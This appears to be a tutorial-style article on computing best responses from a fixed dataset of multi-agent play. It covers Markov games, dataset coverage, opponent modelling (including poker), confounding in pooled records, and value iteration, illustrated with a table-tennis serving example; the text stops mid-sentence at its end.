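# Learning Best Responses from a Fixed Dataset of Multi-Agent Play

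## The problem: finding the best reply from recorded play

Learning a best response from recorded play means using only a fixed set of past games to work out how to play as well as possible against a particular opponent. The idea of a best response comes from game theory, while most of the methods come from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to make decisions from stored data instead of by trial and error. The usual procedure is to estimate the game and the opponent's habits from the record, then compute the best play in the estimated game.

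*Offline Equilibrium Finding* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a table tennis player, A, who is about to face a player B for the first time. A knows the rules, but not which shots B prefers or exactly what B values in a match. A can't practise against B, and a useful simulator would have to capture the physics of the ball, the playing conditions and B's physical limits. But A can study B's past matches. The simplest version of the problem instead assumes that these include earlier games between A and B, so the record lists what both of them did. The agent computing the reply is the *learner* (here A), and the agent it replies to is the *other agent* (here B).

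### Games, strategies and best responses

The standard formal setting is the *Markov game*, which *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) brought into reinforcement learning. In each state $s$, every player picks an action. The state and the actions determine each player's reward $r_i(s, a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ and the probability $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ of each next state $s'$. In table tennis, the state might be the score and the players' positions, the actions might be shots, and the reward might be +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. Play either stops after a fixed number of steps or continues indefinitely, in which case a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives later rewards less weight.

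A *policy* $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as "at match point, serve to the backhand three times in four". A *mixed strategy* $\sigma_i$ is a probability distribution over policies. The player draws one policy from it and then follows that policy. For example, B uses a mixed strategy if B tosses a coin before the match to choose between an attacking and a defensive game plan. Player $i$'s expected return, or expected total reward, is $u_i(\pi_i, \sigma_{-i})$ when $i$ follows $\pi_i$ and the other players use $\sigma_{-i}$. The subscript $-i$ means everyone except $i$.

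A single serve illustrates the remaining definitions. A serves to B's forehand or backhand, and B leans toward one side before the ball arrives. B wins the point if the guess is right, and otherwise A wins it. Suppose B leans to the backhand 70% of the time. Serving to the forehand then gains A an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per serve, and serving to the backhand loses 0.4.

A *best response* is a policy with the highest expected return against given strategies of the others:

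$$BR_i(\sigma_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} u_i(\pi_i, \sigma_{-i}).$$

Against this B, A's best response is to serve to the forehand every time. Randomizing wouldn't help, since a mixture of serves earns only the average of what each serve earns.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. In the serving game, the only equilibrium is for A to serve each way half the time and B to lean each way half the time.

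*Regret* measures how far a player is from best-responding. It is the amount the player could gain by switching to a best response while everyone else carries on as before:

$$\text{Regret}_i(\sigma) = \max_{\pi_i} u_i(\pi_i, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma).$$

If A serves 50:50 and B leans 70:30, A earns 0 but could earn 0.4, so A's regret is 0.4. B's regret is 0, because every way of leaning earns the same against a 50:50 server. *NashConv* is the sum of all players' regrets, here 0.4, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

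Papers define exploitability differently, so their published figures may not be directly comparable. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines it as NashConv divided by the number of players, which would give 0.2 here. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) treats exploitability and NashConv as the same thing in two-player games.

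### Turning the game into a one-player problem

The method rests on a reduction. Hold the other agent's strategy fixed, average over its actions, and what remains is a decision problem with one player in it. Write $a$ for the learner's action and $b$ for the other agent's. The averaged reward and transition, as Bighashdel and colleagues define them, are then

$$r_i^{\sigma_{-i}}(s, a) = \sum_{b} \sigma_{-i}(b \mid s)\, r_i(s, a, b),$$

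$$P^{\sigma_{-i}}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} \sigma_{-i}(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

The reward formula is the calculation that gave 0.4 for a serve to the forehand. For the transition, suppose the serve only sets up the rally. If B leans the wrong way, A gets an attacking position 90% of the time, and if B leans the right way, only 20% of the time. The transition formula treats B's lean as one more source of chance, like a ball clipping the net, so a serve to the forehand leads to an attacking position with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

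The averaged quantities, together with the original states, the learner's own actions, the discount factor and the starting state, make up the *induced decision process*. Its optimal policy is the best response. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) likewise defines the best response as the optimal policy of the single-agent problem that remains once the second player's strategy is fixed. (A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is the other's loss.) The reduction is exact because the learner's return depends on the other agent only through its action probabilities, which are now given. Any method for solving single-agent decision problems can therefore find the best response.

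When the other agent plays a mixed strategy, the learner may need to remember what that agent has done. Say B decides before the match either to lean to the backhand on every serve (probability 0.7) or to lean to the forehand on every serve (0.3). A can't see which plan B drew, so the plan is a hidden variable, but B's past behaviour carries information about it. A learner that treats each serve independently faces a 70:30 split every time, so it always serves to the forehand and averages 4 points over ten serves. If it instead remembers which way B leaned on the first serve, it knows the plan from then on. It then averages 0.4 points on the first serve and wins the other nine, for a total of 9.4 on average.

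Bighashdel and colleagues give two standard ways around this. One is to let the "state" be the complete history of play. The other is to assume *perfect recall*, meaning that players forget nothing they have seen or done. Any mixture over whole policies is then equivalent, by Kuhn's theorem, to a rule that gives action probabilities in each situation. In B's case the equivalent rule is "lean to the backhand with probability 0.7 on the first serve, then repeat". Either way, the $s$ in $\sigma_{-i}(b \mid s)$ must include the relevant history. If it includes only the current position, the averaging formulas describe an opponent who redraws a plan at every step, and the computed "best response" is a response to that opponent instead of the actual one.

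### The record and what it covers

So far the learner knows the rules and the other agent's strategy. In the offline problem it has a fixed dataset of joint play instead:

$$D = \{(s_t,\ a_{1,t}, \ldots, a_{n,t},\ r_{1,t}, \ldots, r_{n,t},\ s_{t+1})\}.$$

Each entry lists a state, the action each agent took there, the reward each received, and the next state. The joint policy that generated the entries is the *behaviour policy*, written $\beta$. The learner may not know $\beta$, and Li and colleagues assume that it doesn't.

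*Occupancy* is how often a joint policy visits each combination of state and actions. For two players, Cui and Du write $d_h^{\pi}(s, a, b)$ for the probability that the players are in state $s$ and choose actions $a$ and $b$ at step $h$ when they follow the joint policy $\pi$. For games without a fixed end, theorists use a discounted average of these probabilities over all steps, as Jiang and Xie (2025) do for the single-agent case in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*.

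A dataset *covers* a joint policy if it contains every combination the policy can visit:

$$d_h^{\pi}(s, a, b) > 0 \ \Rightarrow\ (s, a, b) \in D \text{ at step } h.$$

If A has never served short to B, the record covers no policy that includes a short serve. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) uses essentially this definition. Cui and Du's definition differs slightly in requiring the behaviour policy to give each such combination a positive probability. The two definitions can give different results when the record is small. A combination that occurs once in 10,000 games meets Cui and Du's requirement, but a record of 1,000 games will miss it about nine times in ten.

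Coverage also comes in degrees, which *concentrability* measures. It is the largest ratio between the target policy's occupancy and the data's:

$$C(\pi) = \max_{h, s, a, b} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s, a, b)}{d_h^{\beta}(s, a, b)}.$$

Suppose A served to the forehand on only 10% of recorded points. The best response serves there every time, so the ratio on the first serve is 1/0.1 = 10, because B's leaning probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel. If A had never served to the forehand, the ratio would be infinite.

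An agent that can still play can remedy poor coverage by trying the neglected action. An offline agent is limited to what the behaviour policy happened to visit, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its coverage as "inherited, not constructed". *Distribution shift* is the resulting difference between what the data contain and what the learned policy will meet, or between $d^{\beta}$ and $d^{(\pi_i, \sigma_{-i})}$. Some shift is unavoidable because, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) points out, a policy can only improve on the recorded behaviour by doing something different from it. The learner therefore always has to estimate what would have happened if it had acted otherwise, and these estimates are weakest where the data don't show the outcome.

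### Three uses of the same computation

People compute best responses for different reasons, and the reason affects what the record has to contain.

The obvious reason to learn a best reply is to beat an opponent who will keep playing as before. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) says that modelling such an opponent is relatively straightforward when nothing is hidden, since the learner can count what the opponent did at each decision point. It is much harder in poker, where the opponent's cards are private, so the learner may not know which decision point the opponent was at. A bigger worry is that the opponent may change. Always serving to the forehand earns A 0.4 a point against the old B but loses every point to a B who has caught on. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) adds that learning to beat the recorded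 opponents is of little use if they played badly, for instance at random, because real opponents will usually be better.

We can reverse the roles to measure the learner's own weakness. We fix the learner's policy, average over its actions, and solve for the other agent's best response. In a zero-sum game, the better that response does, the more exploitable the learner is. We already know the learner's policy, so only the rules and the other agent's rewards have to come from the record. The gaps that matter are now the shots B has never tried against A. Exploitability is also a limited measure of skill. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns, and both are maximally exploitable. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find the winning reply.

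Some algorithms that search for a Nash equilibrium also compute best responses repeatedly. In *fictitious play*, which Brown proposed in 1951, each player repeatedly computes a best response to the average of its opponent's past play. In two-player zero-sum games these averages converge to an equilibrium, though according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially.

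*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced *policy space response oracles*, or PSRO. PSRO keeps a growing set of policies for each player. At each step, it computes a mixed strategy over each set, then adds a best response to the other players' mixtures. Fictitious play is the special case in which the mixture weights all earlier policies equally. The older double oracle algorithm is the case in which the mixture is an equilibrium of the game restricted to the policies found so far.

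These algorithms can also use stored data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) presents a version of fictitious play in which each agent keeps a memory of past games. This memory approximates the decision process the agent faces when the others play their average strategy, so solving that process gives an approximate best response. In each round of PSRO, Bighashdel and colleagues collect one dataset while all players use their current mixed strategies, then compute every player's best response from that dataset, which is the full offline problem.

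### The difference from ordinary offline reinforcement learning

Averaging over the other agent's actions gives an induced decision process that looks like any other single-agent problem, so a standard offline method can be applied to it. But as Littman pointed out in 1994, the single-agent framework can only treat other agents as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Many standard applications already treat people this way. Jiang and Xie mention patients, users and students, all of whom are hard to simulate. Unlike a patient, who doesn't ordinarily study the treatment policy in order to defeat it, B has every reason to study A's serve, so B's behaviour may not stay fixed.

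That assumption enters the averaging formulas through the other agent's strategy, $\sigma_{-i}$, which may change from match to match even though the rules of the game, $P$ and $r_i$, stay the same. Suppose B starts leaning to the backhand 40% of the time instead of 70%. In the one-serve game, the value of a serve to the forehand falls from 0.4 to −0.2, and in the rally version, the chance of an attacking position falls from 0.69 to 0.48. A learner that stored only the averages has to start again. A learner that kept its estimate of the rules separate from its estimate of B can put B's new strategy into the same formulas, provided the record includes every agent's actions and not just the learner's.

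A change in B's play also worsens distribution shift, because its effect multiplies with that of A's change. In the record, A served to the forehand 10% of the time and B leaned that way 30% of the time, so the two coincided on 3% of points. If A now always serves to the forehand and B learns to lean there 90% of the time, they coincide on 90% of points. The concentrability ratio is then 30, with a factor of 10 from A's change and 3 from B's. Li and colleagues list this coupling between shifts in the opponents' actions and shifts in the course of the game as one reason the multi-agent problem is harder than the single-agent one.

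The assumption that $\sigma_{-i}$ is fixed is correct when the opponent is a program whose code will not change. In a search for an equilibrium, it can hold for only one step at a time, because the other agent will then compute its own best response.

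## Estimating the game and the other agent from the record

The averaging formulas need the transition probabilities $P$, the rewards $r_i$ and the other agent's strategy $\sigma_{-i}$. An offline learner has to estimate whichever of these it doesn't already know. In a small game, where the same situations recur often, it can do this by counting.

### Two ways to count

Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of recorded steps at which the learner took action $a$ in state $s$, and likewise for other combinations. The quickest method counts what followed each of the learner's own actions and ignores what the other agent did:

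$$\hat P_{\text{abs}}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}, \qquad \hat r_{\text{abs}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N(s,a)} \sum_{t:\, s_t=s,\, a_t=a} r_{i,t}.$$

This *absorbed* model treats the other agent as part of the environment. If A served to the forehand 100 times and reached an attacking position after 69 of those serves, the estimated probability of reaching one after that serve is 0.69. The record only has to contain A's side of the game.

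The alternative is to estimate the rules and the other agent's policy separately:

$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a,b) = \frac{N(s,a,b,s')}{N(s,a,b)}, \qquad \hat\sigma_{-i}(b \mid s) = \frac{N(s,b)}{N(s)}.$$

The estimated reward $\hat r_i(s,a,b)$ is the average reward over the same $N(s,a,b)$ steps. The learner then puts these estimates into the averaging formulas:

$$\hat P_{\text{sep}}(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \hat\sigma_{-i}(b \mid s)\, \hat P(s' \mid s,a,b), \qquad \hat r_{\text{sep}}(s,a) = \sum_b \hat\sigma_{-i}(b \mid s)\, \hat r_i(s,a,b).$$

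Estimating B separately requires a log of both agents' actions, but it lets A learn about B from every point. B leans before the ball arrives, so B's leans on backhand serves are also evidence about what B will do on a forehand serve. Suppose A served to the forehand on 100 of 1,000 points. The absorbed model in effect estimates B's 70% lean from those 100 points, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The separate estimate uses all 1,000 points, which reduces the standard error to about 1.4 percentage points.

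Unlike the absorbed averages, the estimated rules also stay valid if B changes. *Offline Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which two agents learn from absorbed counts while both are changing. The best pair of actions leads to an outcome worth 6, but agent 2 took its action in that pair in only 40% of the recorded cases. Agent 1 therefore undervalues its own action in the pair, and the two agents settle on a pair worth 5.

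The exact difference between the models appears when we split the absorbed count by the other agent's action:

$$\hat P_{\text{abs}}(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \frac{N(s,a,b)}{N(s,a)}\, \hat P(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

The absorbed model weights each $b$ by how often it occurred together with $a$, while the separate model weights it by how often it occurred overall. With enough data, these weights agree if the agents chose independently in each state. With little data, the absorbed model can hide the fact that a combination of actions never occurred. For example, if A served to the forehand only twice and B leaned the wrong way both times, the absorbed model values the forehand serve at a full point. The separate model puts 30% of the weight on the combination that never occurred, so the learner can detect that an estimate is missing.

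### Games too large to count

In a large game most situations occur once or never, so counts are useless. Li and colleagues replace the table of counts with a neural network. Its input is the current game state and the action of the player whose turn it is. Its output is the next state, the rewards of all players, and other information such as the next legal actions and whether the game has ended. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta_e$ to minimize the mean squared error over the record:

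$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{env}} = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{MSE}\big((s_{t+1}, r_{t+1}),\ E(s_t, a;\, \theta_e)\big)\big].$$

Li and colleagues use one network for all players because an absorbed model would need retraining for each new opponent strategy, which would be very slow in an equilibrium search.

When chance affects the outcome, the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, which may not itself be possible. If a ball that clips the net drops left or right equally often, the network will predict that it lands in the middle. Li and colleagues instead treat chance as a separate player. The network predicts whether a chance event comes next and which outcomes are possible, and the program then draws one of them.

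Li and colleagues concluded that performance depended mainly on the learned model, because two quite different equilibrium algorithms gave almost the same results on their model of Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Nguyen and Wellman train several networks and average their predictions, which also lets them use disagreement between the networks as a measure of uncertainty.

The other agent's policy needs its own model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how to train a network by supervised learning to predict the other agent's next action from the learner's observations.

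### The other agent's decision problem

The estimated rules also give B's decision problem, once we average over A's policy $\pi_i$ instead of B's:

$$\hat P^{\pi_i}(s' \mid s,b) = \sum_a \pi_i(a \mid s)\, \hat P(s' \mid s,a,b), \qquad \hat r_{-i}^{\pi_i}(s,b) = \sum_a \pi_i(a \mid s)\, \hat r_{-i}(s,a,b).$$

In the rally version of the serving game, A's chance of an attacking position was 90% after a wrong lean by B and 20% after a correct one. The recorded A served to the forehand on 10% of points. Against this policy, A gets an attacking position 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27% of the time if B leans to the backhand and 83% if B leans to the forehand, so B should lean to the backhand. But if A's new policy is to serve to the forehand every time, A gets an attacking position 90% of the time if B leans to the backhand and 20% if B leans to the forehand, so B should lean to the forehand.

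An absorbed model built from B's side would still contain 27% and 83%, so the best reply under that model would be the worst possible reply to A's new serve. A therefore can't use the absorbed model to predict how B would respond to a policy that A has never played.

Treating the opponent as part of the environment works if the opponent is fixed, and one record can supply such a view of the game for each player. Chen and colleagues do this in games where players take turns. For each player, they keep only the moments when that player acted and what the player knew at the time. The other players' moves then look like random changes between those moments.

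### When the record lacks the other agent's rewards

B's decision problem includes B's rewards, which the record may not list. This isn't a problem in a two-player zero-sum game, because B's reward is the negative of A's, but it is when B may care about something besides the score, such as saving energy for the next match.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer rewards from behaviour by looking for rewards that would make the behaviour optimal. But there are always many such rewards. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

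Games make the ambiguity worse. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) shows this with the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare, and we observe both hunting stag. If this is a Nash equilibrium, we learn only that neither hunter would gain by switching to hare alone. The observation doesn't constrain the payoffs for a hunter whose partner hunts hare. In the usual stag hunt, the best reply to a hare hunter is to hunt hare as well. But Freihaut and Ramponi give another payoff table that fits the observation equally well, in which each hunter gets -1 if both hunt hare and 0 if they choose differently, so the best reply to a hare hunter is to hunt stag.

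This is a serious problem for best-response calculations. B's recorded play is evidence of what B prefers when A plays as recorded, but A's best response depends on what B would prefer if A played differently, and more data of the same kind won't show that. Freihaut and Ramponi also bound the number of samples needed to recover the set of possible rewards, but they assume that the learner can sample any state and joint action, which an offline learner can't do.

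Stronger assumptions about behaviour narrow the set. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, study zero-sum games in which neither player's rewards are known. They assume that players make mistakes in a regular way, choosing better actions more often but not always. Write $\nu(b)$ for the probability that B chooses $b$, and $u(b)$ for B's expected payoff from $b$ against A's recorded strategy. Then

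$$\ln \frac{\nu(b)}{\nu(b')} = \eta\,\big[u(b) - u(b')\big],$$

where a larger $\eta$ means fewer mistakes. If B leans to the backhand 70% of the time, B must value that lean above the other by $\ln(0.7/0.3)/\eta \approx 0.85/\eta$. This is a single number that combines B's payoffs against both serves.

If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, there are $m+n-2$ such equations and $mn$ unknown payoffs. Even the serving game has only two equations for four payoffs. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that the payoffs are a weighted sum of $d$ known features. They prove that the weights are unique exactly when the equations have rank $d$, which requires $d \le m+n-2$. Otherwise their method estimates the whole set of payoffs that fit. A learner can compute B's best reply under several payoffs from this set, and if the replies agree, it does not need to know which payoffs are correct. But the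 inference still depends on whether the players were in this particular kind of equilibrium when they made the record, which is usually not guaranteed.

### Strategies drawn once per game

The estimate $\hat\sigma_{-i}(b \mid s)$ has no memory, so it goes wrong if B draws a policy before the match and keeps to it.

Imagine that B picks an attacking or a defensive plan with equal probability. The attacking B comes to the net on 80% of points and smashes 90% of the time when there. The defensive B comes to the net on 20% of points and smashes 10% of the time. Four fifths of the recorded net visits belong to the attacking plan, so counting gives a smash rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. In general, counting over pooled policies $\pi_j$ estimates

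$$\sum_j p(j \mid s)\, \pi_j(b \mid s),$$

where $p(j \mid s)$ is the share of visits to $s$ that came from policy $j$. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) derives this average and points out that the weights depend on the state.

A should expect B to smash about 90% or about 10% of the time, depending on which B it faces, because no actual B smashes 74% of the time. After one smash at the net, the probability that B is following the attacking plan rises from 0.8 to 0.97, and the predicted smash rate on B's next visit to the net rises to about 0.89.

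The 74% smash rate also depends on how A plays. If A starts serving short, so that both plans bring B to the net 80% of the time, the smash rate there falls to 50% although B's strategy hasn't changed. The learner's own policy affects how often each plan brings B to the net, so a memoryless estimate can fail as soon as the learner plays something new. Including the history of play in the state again fixes this. Chen and colleagues use the corresponding formula to merge two policies into one, weighting each policy at each decision point by its probability of being drawn times the probability that its own earlier choices lead there.

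The drawback is that the number of possible histories grows quickly. Two serves and two leans give four possible outcomes per point, and so 1,024 possible histories after five points. Computing $N(h,b)/N(h)$ for each history $h$ is infeasible for long matches.

It is much cheaper to model each policy separately if the learner knows which policy played which game. Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, take this route for an opponent that draws a policy at the start of each episode. They first learn $Q(s,a \mid \pi_j)$, the value of each action against each policy. They then weight these values by the current probability $\psi$ that each policy is the one in play:

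$$Q(s,a \mid \sigma_{-i}) = \sum_j \psi(\pi_j \mid s, \sigma_{-i})\, Q(s,a \mid \pi_j).$$

This is exact when there is a single decision and $\psi$ is set to the drawing probabilities. In longer games it is an approximation because it does not account for what the learner will find out later, so it assigns no value to a serve whose main use is to reveal B's plan. Smith and colleagues also describe an exact version based on value iteration, but it needs a model of play against every policy.

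PSRO generates its own policies, so it can label each game with the policies that played it. Records of human matches usually lack these labels.

### Play pooled from different stages of training

Many records come from agents that were still learning. For instance, the "learning datasets" of Li and colleagues consist of games recorded while an algorithm searched for an equilibrium. Pooling such games can make the agents' actions look connected when they weren't.

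Suppose the record covers two stages of equal length. In the first, A serves to the backhand 80% of the time, and B has learned to lean that way 80% of the time. In the second, A serves to the forehand 80% of the time, and B has learned to lean that way 80% of the time. Within each stage, B's lean is independent of A's serve. In the pooled record, however, B leans the right way on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of points, whichever way A serves, so B seems to read the serve before A hits it.

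The estimates for the one-serve game then come apart:

| Estimate | Serve to forehand | Serve to backhand |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbed model, pooled record | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Separate model, pooled record | 0 | 0 |
| Separate model, late stage only | −0.6 | +0.6 |

The absorbed model predicts that every serve loses. The separate model removes the false connection, but it describes an average B who leans each way half the time. If the opponent is the current B, only the last row is right, and A should always serve to the backhand. The rules don't change between stages, so they can still be estimated from the entire record, but B has to be estimated from the late games.

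A simple way to check whether the agents' actions are independent is to compare the frequency of each pair of actions with the product of the two actions' separate frequencies. Half the sum of the absolute differences is 0.18 here, and would be 0 if the actions were independent. Repeating the check within each stage shows whether the stages cause the dependence.

The training stage is an example of a *confounder*, a variable missing from the record that affects both the actions and their results. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (2022) studies records made by a policy that could see something the log omits, and warns that standard offline methods are biased in this case. For instance, an earlier A may have watched B's posture and served to the forehand only when B was leaning the other way. The record would show forehand serves winning nearly every time, so a learner that can't see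 B's posture would overestimate how often its own forehand serves would win.

Correlated play also leaves gaps in the estimated rules, since some pairs of actions hardly ever occur. In *Partial Action Replacement*, Jin and Montana (2025) tested a method that changes one agent's action at a time and keeps the others' recorded actions. On a cooperative navigation task with data from random play, it scored 77.7, compared with 62.2 for a method that changes all the actions together. On expert data it scored 97.2, compared with 112 for the other method. Jin and Montana attribute the lower score partly to coordinated experts using a narrow range of action combinations, so that changing even one action may lead outside the data, and partly to their method missing the value of coordinated moves.

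Sometimes the correlation is real and the model should keep it. *Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Score Decomposition* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two robots that must pick the same one of two apples. Suppose both go left in half the recorded games and both go right in the rest. If each robot's policy is estimated separately, each has a 50% chance of going left, so the model predicts that they will split up half the time, although they never do in the record. For $n$ agents with two such modes, the distance between the true joint policy and the product of the separate ones is $1 - 2^{1-n}$ on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.5 for two agents and 0.998 for ten. Qiao and colleagues avoid this error by predicting the first agent's action, then the second's given the first's, and so on.

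*Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies* (2020) uses a similar factorization, $\pi(a,b \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s,b)\,\pi(b \mid s)$, which can describe any joint record exactly. But if A and B move at the same time, B can't react to A's new choice, so a model in which B does react will give wrong values for a best response, even if it fits the record exactly. A learner facing a team should therefore model how the team's actions depend on each other, but not let them depend on its own simultaneous move.

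### Unseen decisions and hidden cards

Poker researchers have long modeled opponents. Poker raises two further difficulties, because some decision points never occur in the record and players hold private cards.

Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, model an opponent in two-player limit Texas hold'em by counting its actions. They assume that the record reveals both players' cards, and group similar hands to shrink the game from about $9 \times 10^{17}$ states to about $6 \times 10^9$. The model gives each action a probability equal to its share of the opponent's recorded choices at that decision point. Where the opponent has no recorded choices, the model always calls, matching the bet. Other defaults tried in earlier work did far worse.

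Any default is a guess, and a best response exploits it as readily as it exploits the opponent's real habits. Johanson and Bowling found that with fewer than 100,000 recorded games, relying more heavily on the model made their strategies easier to exploit and worse against the actual opponent. A million games of the opponent playing itself were of no use, because the response led to too many situations where the model had to use the default. A million games against a program that never folds, which forces the opponent into many more situations, worked much better.

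A Bayesian model replaces the fixed default with a prior that fades as data arrive. With a *Dirichlet* prior, the learner starts with $\alpha_b$ imaginary observations of each action $b$:

$$\hat\sigma_{-i}(b \mid s) = \frac{N(s,b) + \alpha_b}{N(s) + \sum_{b'} \alpha_{b'}}.$$

If there are two actions and each action's count starts at 2, then three calls and no folds give a calling probability of 5/7, or about 0.71. Plain counting would give 1. At an unseen decision point the estimate is 0.5, which is still a guess, but the model also records that no data support it.

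Private cards make the separate model harder to estimate than the absorbed model. For the absorbed model, the learner can count from its own observations, because the results already average over the opponent's cards. But to estimate the opponent's policy, the learner needs to know which cards the opponent held. In Kuhn poker, if A bets, A sees B's card only when B calls. If A counted only the hands where it saw B's card, it would estimate that B never folds to a bet.

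Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, work first presented in 2005, deal with this by summing over the cards the opponent might have held. They treat the deck's probabilities as known, so that all the uncertainty concerns the opponent. For a hand that ends in a fold,

$$P(\text{hand} \mid \sigma_{-i}) \propto \sum_{c} \prod_k \sigma_{-i}(b_k \mid h_k, c),$$

where $c$ runs over the possible private cards and $h_k$ is the public history at the opponent's $k$-th decision. For example, suppose that A bets with the king and B folds. B held the queen or the jack with equal probability. If A currently believes that B folds the queen half the time and the jack always, the fold is twice as likely to have come from the jack.

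The exact calculation takes too much computation except in small games with few observations, so Southey and colleagues draw a limited number of candidate strategies from the prior and work out how well each fits the data. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* shows that this shortcut can fail even with unlimited data. If the opponent plays rock 80% of the time in rock-paper-scissors but no candidate plays it more than 50% of the time, no weighted average of the candidates can reach 80%. Even when the true strategy is an average of the candidates, the weight usually ends up on a single, incorrect candidate.

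The paper's alternative searches over all strategies. It describes a strategy by the probability $y_r$ that the opponent's own choices produce each whole sequence of actions $r$, and solves

$$\max_{y}\ \sum_r (\alpha_r - 1)\ln y_r + \sum_t \ln \sum_{r \in o_t} q_r\, y_r.$$

Here $\alpha_r$ comes from the prior, $o_t$ is the set of sequences that fit what the learner saw in hand $t$, and $q_r$ gives their relative chance probabilities. The $y_r$ must also form a valid strategy. If every $\alpha_r$ is at least 1, the problem is concave, so any local maximum is a global one and standard methods can find it. The formula doesn't include payoffs, so the learner can estimate the opponent's policy before it knows the opponent's rewards.

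In tests on Kuhn poker against 100 random opponents, the new method was earning 0.573 per hand on average after 3,000 hands. A perfect best response would earn 0.576, and the three sampling methods earned between 0.537 and 0.557. The conditions were favourable because the game is tiny and the opponents came from the prior the method uses.

The guarantee that the model approaches the true strategy also requires the learner to keep playing strategies whose results together can distinguish every possible opponent strategy. According to the paper, visiting every one of the opponent's decision points isn't enough, and best-responding to the current model may not collect the necessary observations. An offline learner can't choose which observations to collect. If A checked in every recorded hand of Kuhn poker, B never faced a bet, and even a million such hands would contain no evidence of how often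 B would call one.

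## Computing the best response by value iteration

Once the learner has estimated the rules, the rewards and the other agent's policy, it can compute a best response without more data. The standard method is *value iteration*, which works out what each state is worth by working backward from the end of play. For example, A needs to know how good 10–9 and 9–10 are before it can decide how to serve at 9–9.

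### Working backward from the last step

Suppose play lasts $H$ steps. Let $\hat V_h(s)$ be the most the learner can expect to earn from step $h$ onward if it is in state $s$ and the estimates are right. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Set $\hat V_{H+1}(s) = 0$ for every state, since there is nothing left to earn after the last step.
2. Start at $h = H$. For each state and each of the learner's actions, average the reward and the continuation value over the other agent's estimated policy:

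$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \sum_b \hat\sigma_{-i}(b \mid s)\Big[\hat r_i(s,a,b) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, \hat V_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

3. Set $\hat V_h(s) = \max_a \hat Q_h(s,a)$, and store the action that gives the maximum as $\hat\pi_h(s)$.
4. Move back one step and repeat steps 2 and 3 until $h = 1$.

The stored actions form a best response in the estimated game. The same recursion gives the exact best response if it uses the true rules and the other agent's true policy. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) describes this exact computation for two-player Markov games. A learner with an absorbed model uses $\hat r_{\text{abs}}$ and $\hat P_{\text{abs}}$ in step 2 and skips the averaging.

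Working backward takes far less computation than checking every plan. In a game with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, there are $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) plans that choose one action for each state and step. The backward pass calculates only 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 action values, because it has already calculated the best value achievable from each next state.

The formula in step 2 requires next-state probabilities for every combination $(s,a,b)$. If a combination never occurs in the dataset, estimating them by counting gives 0/0. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2022) fills such gaps by treating every next state as equally likely. Plain value iteration uses these placeholders in the same way as probabilities estimated from a thousand observations.

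### A worked example

Consider a game with two steps. The learner first goes Left or Right, and both agents see the choice. They then act at the same time:

- At Left, the learner picks $a_1$ or $a_2$. The other agent plays $b_1$ with probability 0.6 and $b_2$ with probability 0.4. The learner scores 1 for $a_1b_1$ or $a_2b_2$, and otherwise 0.
- At Right, the learner picks $x$ or $y$. The other agent plays $u$ with probability 0.9 and $v$ with probability 0.1. The learner scores 1 for $xu$ or $yv$, and otherwise 0.

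The other agent's reward is the negative of the learner's.

Suppose the record contains 1,000 episodes in which the learner chose at random at both steps while the other agent played as above. Each of the four final actions then occurs about 250 times. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of $n$ independent results between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its true mean. With probability at least 95%, the error is at most

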